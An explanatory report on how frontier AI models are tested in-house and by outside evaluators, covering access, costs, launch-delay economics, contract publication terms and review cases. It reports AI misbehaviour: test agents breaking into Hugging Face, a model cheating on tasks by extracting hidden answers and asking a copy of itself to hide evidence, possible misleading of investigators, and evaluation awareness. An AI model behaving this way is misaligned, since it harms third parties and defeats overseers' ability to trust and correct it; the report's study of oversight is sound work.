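# The incentives behind self-evaluation and independent evaluation in AI companies

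## Who tests frontier AI models and how results reach the public

Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before releasing a model, a company tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, whether its safeguards work, and whether it behaves as intended. The company runs most of these tests itself and decides what to publish about them. Outside organisations also test some models, usually by invitation. The public therefore learns most of what it knows about a new model's dangers from the company that sells it.

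### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would be harmful if misused. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, gives models expert-level biology questions and compares their scores with those of human experts. In April 2026 it tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported scores above those of all its human experts. The scores are evidence of knowledge, but making a weapon takes more than knowledge. SecureBio also tested how well the model carried out tasks as an agent, and called those results strong but less conclusive.

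A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections work. LatchBio, a biology software company, gave xAI's Grok 4.6 a mix of routine biology tasks and "red-team" tasks, which imitate misuse and should be refused. xAI reports that Grok refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. Both figures matter because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. xAI points out that no other model in the test passed 50% on both, but Grok still failed to refuse about 40% of the red-team tasks.

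An alignment test checks whether a model's conduct stays within what its developer and users want. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, in a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI cautions that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere, which is known as evaluation awareness.

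Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Testers run a model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and budget. Changing the harness can change the score, so LatchBio used several. Elicitation is the effort to get the model to show the most it can do, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Results also depend on which checkpoint is tested. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point in its training, and it may differ from the version the public gets.

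Developers can also supply versions with the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what a user might be able to do by getting around them. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version close to release beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge benchmarks. A variant without safeguards found a way past some of the screening systems that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a malicious actor. Testing only the version close to release would have left it unclear what the model could do without safeguards.

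When it releases a model, the company publishes a system card that describes its tests, their results, and the model's safeguards. System cards often summarize outside testing as well.

### Who counts as independent

Self-evaluation, also called first-party or in-house evaluation, is testing by the company that built the model. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made the standard complaint about it in a keynote summarised by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Contracted evaluation is testing by an outside body under an agreement with the developer. Independent evaluation is testing by a body that the developer does not control. The degree of independence depends on who pays, who grants access and who controls publication.

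Companies seldom use the word "contracted". They say "third-party", and often "independent". In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), "independent evaluations" are open-ended tests in which outside teams apply their own methods and arrive at their own claims. Those teams sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI also says that it never makes payment contingent on results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) rejects the word for the agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026, on the ground that OpenAI keeps the final say over much of what the assessors may investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

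OpenAI is describing independence of method, while its critics are asking for independence from control. An evaluator can easily have one without the other. In its broadest sense, independence of method does not even require an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says a company's own staff may carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that did the original testing.

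Outsiders can also test a product without any agreement with the developer, but only after release and only with the access customers have. Telling the developer what they found is harder than it should be. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that many researchers did not know which reporting routes existed or which applied to their case.

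Developers invite only a small group of outside organisations to test their models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Its *Scheming research* lists strategic deception and sabotage among the behaviours Apollo tested for in GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies model behaviour such as deception and builds tools for examining what AI agents have done. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. SecureBio covers biology, and Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, covers hacking.

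Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models. Both were originally called "AI Safety Institutes". UK AISI belongs to an international network that completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in 2026, according to AISI (2026).

### What developers use outsiders for

The Forum's report divides outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. They differ a good deal in how far they allow outside assessors to contradict the company.

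Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might re-run a test, review whether it measures what it claims to, or check the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough. The assessor needs documents such as the exact prompts and scoring rules and, for a re-run, a near-identical version of the model. OpenAI used outside reviewers in this way for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Because someone might retrain the models for harm, OpenAI did the retraining itself to see how dangerous they could become, and asked outsiders to critique the method. OpenAI says that few organisations beyond the big labs have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. It changed the procedure in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. This scrutiny is useful, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes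 that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes made in running the test.

Robustness means testing the same safety claim in a different way. The assessor brings its own tasks and its own idea of what might go wrong, or tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would. It needs more hands-on time with the model than a confirmer does. The Forum names METR and Apollo Research as examples.

In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise the company lacks. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists test biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, and rate how much its guidance would help a novice. The Forum says such work is more about designing specialised tests or adding capacity than evaluating safety claims, so the outsiders act more like consultants than a check on the company.

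In the Forum's scheme, internal teams carry out the main risk assessment and outside work complements it. Developers decide how to combine the two. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or past one might also need robustness testing. But the developer's own tests establish how far the model is from the threshold. If those tests underestimate the risk, the model would also receive less of the outside scrutiny that might have corrected the error.

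### From test to publication

For a test result to reach the public, someone has to choose the test, get access to the model, run the test, interpret the outcome and publish it. SecureBio's biology result for GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability both went through these steps, but with different people in charge.

When a company tests its own model, it chooses both the test and the pass mark. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI then chose the benchmarks and expert assessments that would show whether Astra had reached that level. When SecureBio tests a model,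 it chooses the methods, but the company still decides whether to invite outside testers and for which risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI went further in September 2026, publishing four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to.

Internal and external testers differ most in their access to the model. A company's own testers have the model in-house and can start while it is still in training. Outside evaluators get the versions the company provides, for as long as it allows. SecureBio asks for snapshots close to the release configuration and for others without safety filters or safety training. For GPT-5.5, it had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off. It had less time with Astra. According to NPR, which drew on the nonprofit's own disclosure,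 OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted for their working conditions, puts the time often needed for an independent evaluation at 20 business days or more.

Whoever runs the test picks the harness and decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Company staff can repeat a run when a score looks odd. An outside evaluator has the same discretion over its own tasks, but only until its access to the model ends. The developer might also train a model on the outsider's questions, which would spoil them. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely private and compares scores on it with scores on the tasks it shares. It gives developers only summary statistics so that they cannot tune a model to particular items.

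When a company tests its own model, it also interprets the results. OpenAI weighed its own evidence on Astra and concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. That result was inconvenient for OpenAI, which had to strengthen its protections considerably, and it shows that self-evaluation does not always clear a model. SecureBio controls the analysis in its own reports, but the developer decides how to use them and whether to release the model. The developer can also reinterpret an outside score in its own announcement. LatchBio had combined refusals and completed tasks into a single score, and xAI reported the two rates separately, which gave readers more information.

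A company writes its own system card and decides how much detail to include, and NPR found that details of how testers reached their results can be scant. To remedy this for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting what a test includes, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. Outside testers may also publish their own reports. SecureBio sends its report to the developer in advance so that the developer can mark confidential business information for removal, but says that developers may not redact results merely because they are unfavourable. Some contracts require OpenAI's written approval before publication, and how SecureBio's principle fits with them depends on the particular agreement. Similar limits applied to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on private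 information from several companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

### From the 2023 pilots to late 2026

Outside testing before release started informally. In the first half of 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later described this work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations, and said it provided no meaningful oversight, correcting the many people who had taken it for an audit. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on the tasks being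 tested) and never had the final version. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement about the launched model would need both.

The pilots did not quickly become regular practice. METR appears to have had no special access to unreleased models for about a year afterwards, and in 2024 there was little public evidence that other evaluators had it. The exception was Google DeepMind, which shared a model with UK AISI to a minimal extent and let a few outside groups test a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the option of turning off the safety filters. When METR and Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o that year, its text version had already been released.

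By 2025 this had changed, at least at OpenAI. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers, and said that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. For its early 2026 report, METR had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR did not tie this exercise to any product launch.

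In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated on site for a total of six days. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The same month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In November, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire to carry out assessments in its offices. Transluce's six-week assessment was due to start in early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In late September, NPR found no law requiring developers to let outside evaluators in, though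 the European Union's AI Act recommends it.

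## Why in-house testing is faster and cheaper

A company's own testers can start work on an unreleased model sooner than an outside evaluator can, because they have already agreed to confidentiality, have accounts on the company's systems, and know its test software. An outside evaluator has to do all this first, which takes time and makes extra work for the company's staff. Shortly before a launch, the delay can cost the company far more than the evaluator's fee.

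### From contract to company review

External testing starts with legal negotiations. OpenAI's contracts with testers settle who owns the work, what counts as confidential and what the tester may publish. The terms are confidential, apart from excerpts that OpenAI has released, so a new evaluator cannot easily learn what earlier ones negotiated. METR needed a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to advise it on structuring and negotiating the agreements for its Frontier Risk Report, which involved four companies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) suggests that common standards would shorten such negotiations.

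The company then has to decide whom to admit and what to show them, because it has secrets to protect. An evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities, which show the probability it assigns to each possible next word, may be able to work out details of the model's design. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as personnel screening, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. But setting these up takes experienced staff, who may not have the time. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's screening can extend to approving each member of an outside team.

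The evaluator also needs a suitable version of the model and enough capacity to run it, and even a willing developer may not provide these at first. When METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the model's cyber filters hindered this work until OpenAI let the team work without them. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Employees run into such obstacles too, but they know whom to ask for help.

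An outside team also has to connect its own test software (the harness) to the company's systems or learn to use the company's. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. In-house testers have to learn the harness too, but only once, and can then use it to test one checkpoint after another.

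Suppose a test costs $500,000 to build and $20,000 to run. A company that runs it on 25 checkpoints pays $40,000 per checkpoint. An outside evaluator that builds the same test and is invited to run it only once pays $520,000. The company can also save money by drawing on its earlier results, which an outsider who sees only one version doesn't have. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) compares several ways of doing this for a single agent that keeps changing, including stored results and a fixed sample of tasks.

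Outsiders can spread their costs too, if they test models from many developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, for others to use. But an outside evaluator cannot decide how often it will use its tests on unreleased models, because it needs an invitation from the developer.

Analysis takes longer for people who did not build the system. METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI's researchers how the company had put together the data. The developer then reviews the draft, and in this case METR and OpenAI also had to agree on how to describe what OpenAI had removed. An in-house report presumably needs approval too, but everyone who approves it works for the same employer and towards the same launch date.

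### What the tests cost to run

Running a test costs about the same whoever does it, and standard benchmarks cost little to run. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts a full run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, at about $225. Running only a fifth of the tasks costs between $41 and $80, depending on how the tester picks them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking. Testing one agent on the selected benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800 in model usage fees, and all 242 runs together cost about $46,000.

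*EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a team developing an agent tests it again after each change to the instructions, the surrounding software or the model, so a few hundred dollars per test can add up to a substantial sum. Harder tests cost much more. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on ExploitBench, not including the cost of engineers to set up and maintain the system. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free, over six days of investigating the Hugging Face incident.

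Sums like these can determine whether a university group takes part at all, but a frontier developer can easily afford them. The developer also pays only what its own models cost to run, while outsiders pay the list price unless someone gives them credits. Running costs therefore help explain why there are few outside evaluators, but they are a poor explanation of why a company would hesitate to invite one.

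### The price of delay

A simple comparison shows what matters more. If a company cares only about its own profit, outside testing before release pays when

V > F + rT + qL

Here V is the value of the added credibility, F is the evaluator's fee, r is the profit the company loses for each day of delay, and T is the number of days. In the last term, q is the chance that an adverse finding becomes public when in-house testing would have kept it private, and L is what the company would lose as a result.

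These figures are assumptions, chosen only to show how the terms compare: a $1 million fee, a cost of $5 million for each day of delay, and a 20% chance of a damaging disclosure that would cost $100 million.

| Delay caused by outside testing | Fee | Cost of delay | Expected cost of disclosure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | $1M | $105M | $20M | $126M |
| 3 days | $1M | $15M | $20M | $36M |
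| None | $1M | $0 | $20M | $21M |

With a three-week delay, the credibility gained from an independent evaluation has to be worth more than $126 million. The fee is less than 1% of that, so a free evaluator would lower the total only to $125 million. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts credits. Cutting the delay to three days would save $90 million. Without any delay, nearly all of the remaining cost would come from the risk of disclosure.

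Under the same inequality, the longest delay the company would accept is (V − F − qL) / r. If credibility is worth $50 million and the other assumptions stand, the limit is 5.8 days. If credibility is worth less than $21 million, the company would not invite outsiders even if they caused no delay.

T is the number of days by which outside evaluators delay the launch, not the length of their evaluation. If they work alongside the company's own testers and finish at the same time, T is zero, even if the work took a month. A company that gives outsiders access early can therefore have a long evaluation with little delay, if the version they test is close enough to the one it releases. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably over 20 business days.

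The daily loss is also easy to overstate, because some customers will buy the product three weeks later, so part of the profit is only postponed. The loss is more likely to be permanent if a rival launches first and keeps the customers. The value of q depends on the company's own disclosure habits. A developer that always published its bad results would have little to fear from an outsider who found the same thing, because it would have published the result anyway.

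The comparison also leaves out part of the benefit. Outsiders may find a danger that the company's own tests missed, which could save it from a harmful release. They may also show that a model is less dangerous than the company feared. Charnock and colleagues count both among the advantages of wider access, and a sensible company would add them to V. But they are hard to value in advance, whereas everyone at the company knows the launch date. And a company has little financial reason to count harm to other people unless it expects to pay for it.

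### How much time outsiders get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released that year, had a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

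SecureBio's pre-release windows in 2026 also fell well short of that, at eight days for GPT-5.5 and four business days for GPT-6 Astra. These are only a few cases, and better tools may let evaluators do more in a week than they once could, but a week still leaves little time to recover if something goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. Short windows suit developers because they fit the release schedule and do not tie up staff for long.

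Outside evaluators have had more time when they weren't working to a launch date. METR said in a job advertisement that it spent three months on the programme behind its first Frontier Risk Report. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on how they use and monitor their AI agents. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and trying to disable or fool the monitoring software.

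The assessment held up no product, so its three months did not incur the cost of a delayed release, which would have been $450 million at the $5 million a day assumed above. METR also argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than tests of one model at its release. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 also run longer than a pre-release window. Apollo Research is due to work inside the company for four months, according to Mother Jones.

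### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI and an outside team both investigated the Hugging Face incident, which allows a rough comparison of in-house and independent investigations. OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the attack and published its technical report 37 days later, on 26 August. The outside team, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, arrived on 29 July and also published its report on 26 August.

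The outside team was therefore no slower than OpenAI, but it had a narrower job. OpenAI's report runs from the first warning signs in May to the company's plans for preventing another attack, while the outside team concentrated on how the agents behaved during one week in July. The outside team's report was still longer, at 91 pages to OpenAI's 37 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

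METR's investigators were originally meant to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, largely because of problems with the data. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request what they needed. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this left gaps. On the third visit, 17 days after they first arrived, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of 1,196. An in-house team could largely have avoided this wait for data.

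OpenAI provided staff time as well as credits for the visits. Nine of its researchers spoke to the three investigators in some depth, during what METR calls an unusually busy period. METR praised their openness and said the broader data had made the report much stronger.

The investigators could not read most of even the better data because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. Greenblatt later complained, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often overconfident or "really hard to understand".

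Mother Jones took all this to mean that the study was incomplete. METR replied that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. Both points seem fair. The main findings rest on evidence the team checked in several ways, such as tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The individual stories about what agents did and why are less certain, and with more time, people could have checked more of them by hand. OpenAI's staff faced the same mass of logs but could return to them whenever they liked.

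### Reviewing a test instead of repeating it

For gpt-oss, OpenAI had outsiders review its retraining experiments rather than repeat them. The experiments tested whether a malicious user could retrain the models to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking, which is one level below "Critical" in OpenAI's policy. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of its test runs and details of its training method, and the reviewers sent back structured recommendations.

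OpenAI's reason was that few groups outside the big labs had suitable infrastructure and expertise. An outside team with weaker resources would probably have produced a weaker attack, and its results would have revealed little about the worst case and might have been falsely reassuring. On this view, the reviewers were more useful checking OpenAI's method for flaws.

The argument is convincing but limited. A review still took weeks, so it mainly avoided duplicated work and computing, and did not necessarily save time. The developer also has partial control over the shortage of resources. OpenAI could lend outsiders computing power for training, as it later lent METR a great deal of capacity for running models. That would be harder to arrange and would expose more of its methods, but it would let someone else produce the evidence. OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews in other cases where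 access or infrastructure makes outside testing impractical. Such cases will become more common as tests grow more expensive.

### Where outsiders are faster

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in at Hugging Face even though it had direct access to the logs. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research environment. OpenAI's responders traced it to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using a software store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini reports that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI took three more days to connect the attack with its own agents.

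Hugging Face was a victim, not an evaluator, but the case shows that people outside a company can see things its own staff have overlooked. Far more outsiders can test a model after its release, because they no longer need a contract, clearance or invitation, and they can all start on the same day. If fifty groups each spend a week on a new model, they put in nearly a year of work. The developer pays no fee and loses no sales to delay, because the model is already on the market.

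Outsiders also try a wider range of harnesses, the software that surrounds a model. When *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* collected results from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well agents work at a computer's command line, it listed 101 agents built on 23 different harnesses. Each agent had attempted 89 tasks five times, for a total of about 45,000 attempts. A company has good reason to try its own model in several harnesses, but much less reason to try other companies' models that way. Chen and colleagues add that a result is more credible when evaluators with different approaches agree on it, and that disagreement can expose a vague definition or a limit of one of the tests.

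Testing a public product has its own drawbacks. Safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can keep a tester from collecting enough results for reliable statistics. Chen and colleagues note that the leading developers now show customers only summaries of a model's reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why an agent did something. Some researchers also worry about retaliation. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favour safe harbours, which legally protect outside evaluators, and expect this protection to bring out information beyond what developers disclose.

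The greatest handicap of outside testing after launch is its timing. If fifty groups find a serious flaw a week after launch, customers and anyone who wants to misuse the model have already had access to it for a week. If the model's weights are public, the company cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

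## Who may edit or block a finding before publication

An outside team that tests a model before its release usually has to show the developer a draft of its report. Their agreement determines what the developer may do with the draft. In a confidentiality review, the developer checks it for trade secrets and dangerous details and has them removed. Editorial control also lets the developer decide what the report concludes or whether it is published. Readers can confuse the two, since a company may promise a confidentiality review while its contract lets it block the whole report.

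### When a company reports on itself

A company's management can change or withhold any part of its own system card. Anthropic was fairly open about who wrote one of its safety reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was very little risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Anthropic named the four authors and two internal reviewers and published the internal review, but the people named on a report are not necessarily the ones who can block its publication.

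An employee who thinks a published report is misleading has little freedom to say so in public, because employers normally bind staff to confidentiality, which would cover unpublished test results. Objecting inside the company is easier. METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had objected internally to its pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that nobody had reported a breach of its safety policy relating to sabotage. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers to its questions. It managed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

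A company that controls the text can easily delay a result or leave it out. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google mentioned many tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and that Anthropic did the same several times in a much longer document. Outsiders could see that something was missing in these cases, but they have no way of knowing about a test that a company never mentions.

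A company can also publish a result but word it badly. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. At first, three thought this likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic went back to these five and then wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls this inaccurate, because one of the five never directly answered the question. The other 15 put the chance below 50%, which was the lowest option on the form.

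Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in its system card, so it was hardly hiding the disagreement. But the error was hard to catch from outside. An earlier METR review had repeated the claim that all five changed their answers, even though METR had read an unredacted Anthropic report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic during its next review and expected the company to correct the text.

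### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI released contract excerpts that show how much control it keeps over what outside testers can publish. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. They use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one agreement, and a particular tester may not have agreed to all of the terms.

The publication clause allows a tester to use its work for research, teaching and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be noncommercial, it must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission, and the tester must submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it. The tester needs this approval even for a paper that contains nothing confidential, and the clause does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing.

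The same clause makes the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with any work the tester produced by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the general public does not have it on the date the tester proposes to publish, and this applies separately to each version and snapshot. Suppose an outside team finds that a checkpoint deceives its users, and OpenAI retrains the model and releases a better-behaved version. The team's results for the checkpoint still count as outputs of an unreleased model, because the public never got that snapshot, even though its results for the released version no longer do. OpenAI could therefore approve a paper about the released version and keep the earlier deception out of it.

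Another excerpt defines confidential information more broadly, as whatever the tester learns about OpenAI's business and technology, all of the tester's work product, and the terms of the agreement. A tester bound by this definition would need OpenAI's consent to tell readers that OpenAI could have blocked the report. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester rightfully received from someone else.

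Another excerpt limits confidentiality to two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the tester must protect for as long as they remain secret. Two years is a long time for a frontier model. If this term applied to a tester of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, the tester would have to wait until the summer of 2027 to share what it learned before the release, and OpenAI already had a new flagship by September 2026.

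The most generous exception in this excerpt also lets researchers include information in noncommercial publications without OpenAI's approval if it comes from a version OpenAI has made generally available. They still need approval for results from any other version. They may also disclose what they worked out independently. If a law or court order requires disclosure, they may comply, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

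OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such reviews. The list shows that OpenAI approves some outside work, but not how often it refuses, because a report that OpenAI blocked would not be on it.

The cuts that outsiders know about seem fairly mild. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was cut from a METR report, apparently the one on GPT-5. The list included details of a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought the review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

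### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that opened with a note on its independence. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve METR's conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to the review, or make any other change it considered problematic.

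METR could publish anything that rested only on information that had since become public, but it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still called the arrangement "an excellent step forward" and said it was very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for accidental leaks.

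The communications team's involvement is a little odd, because communications staff usually look after a company's reputation, whereas lawyers and engineers can identify a trade secret. The team may only have been coordinating the announcement, but its role would have mattered less if there had been a formal agreement on the grounds for removal.

OpenAI let METR publish some unflattering material. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR also reported incidents that OpenAI had shared with it, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

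The cheating made METR's main measurement, the model's time horizon, unreliable. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

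METR trusted none of these figures because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. An estimate of 270 hours was also far beyond what its tasks could reliably measure, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR therefore had to use other evidence to judge the risk. It concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. If those scores were still private, OpenAI had the legal right to block this conclusion. It had little reason to, because the conclusion was reassuring, but it could also have blocked an alarming conclusion based on the same scores.

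### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. METR assesses Anthropic's evidence and reasoning and sometimes adds its own test results. The terms of these reviews have changed since the first one, in October 2025.

That review went through a publication check under a non-disclosure agreement, with the same informal understanding that METR later had with OpenAI. Anthropic made no changes to the text, but the review had already changed a good deal while the two sides were discussing Anthropic's drafts. An earlier version listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues.

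A drop like that could mean that the company had persuaded its reviewer to change its mind, but METR says that Anthropic's published report dealt with many of the issues. For example, Anthropic had at first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A developer that sees criticism before publication can correct its own mistakes as well as object.

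Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its latest model. METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. It also published two versions of the review, one for each draft of Anthropic's report, so readers could see which criticisms it had dropped.

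Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was conducting the review. This made the veto harder to use quietly, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

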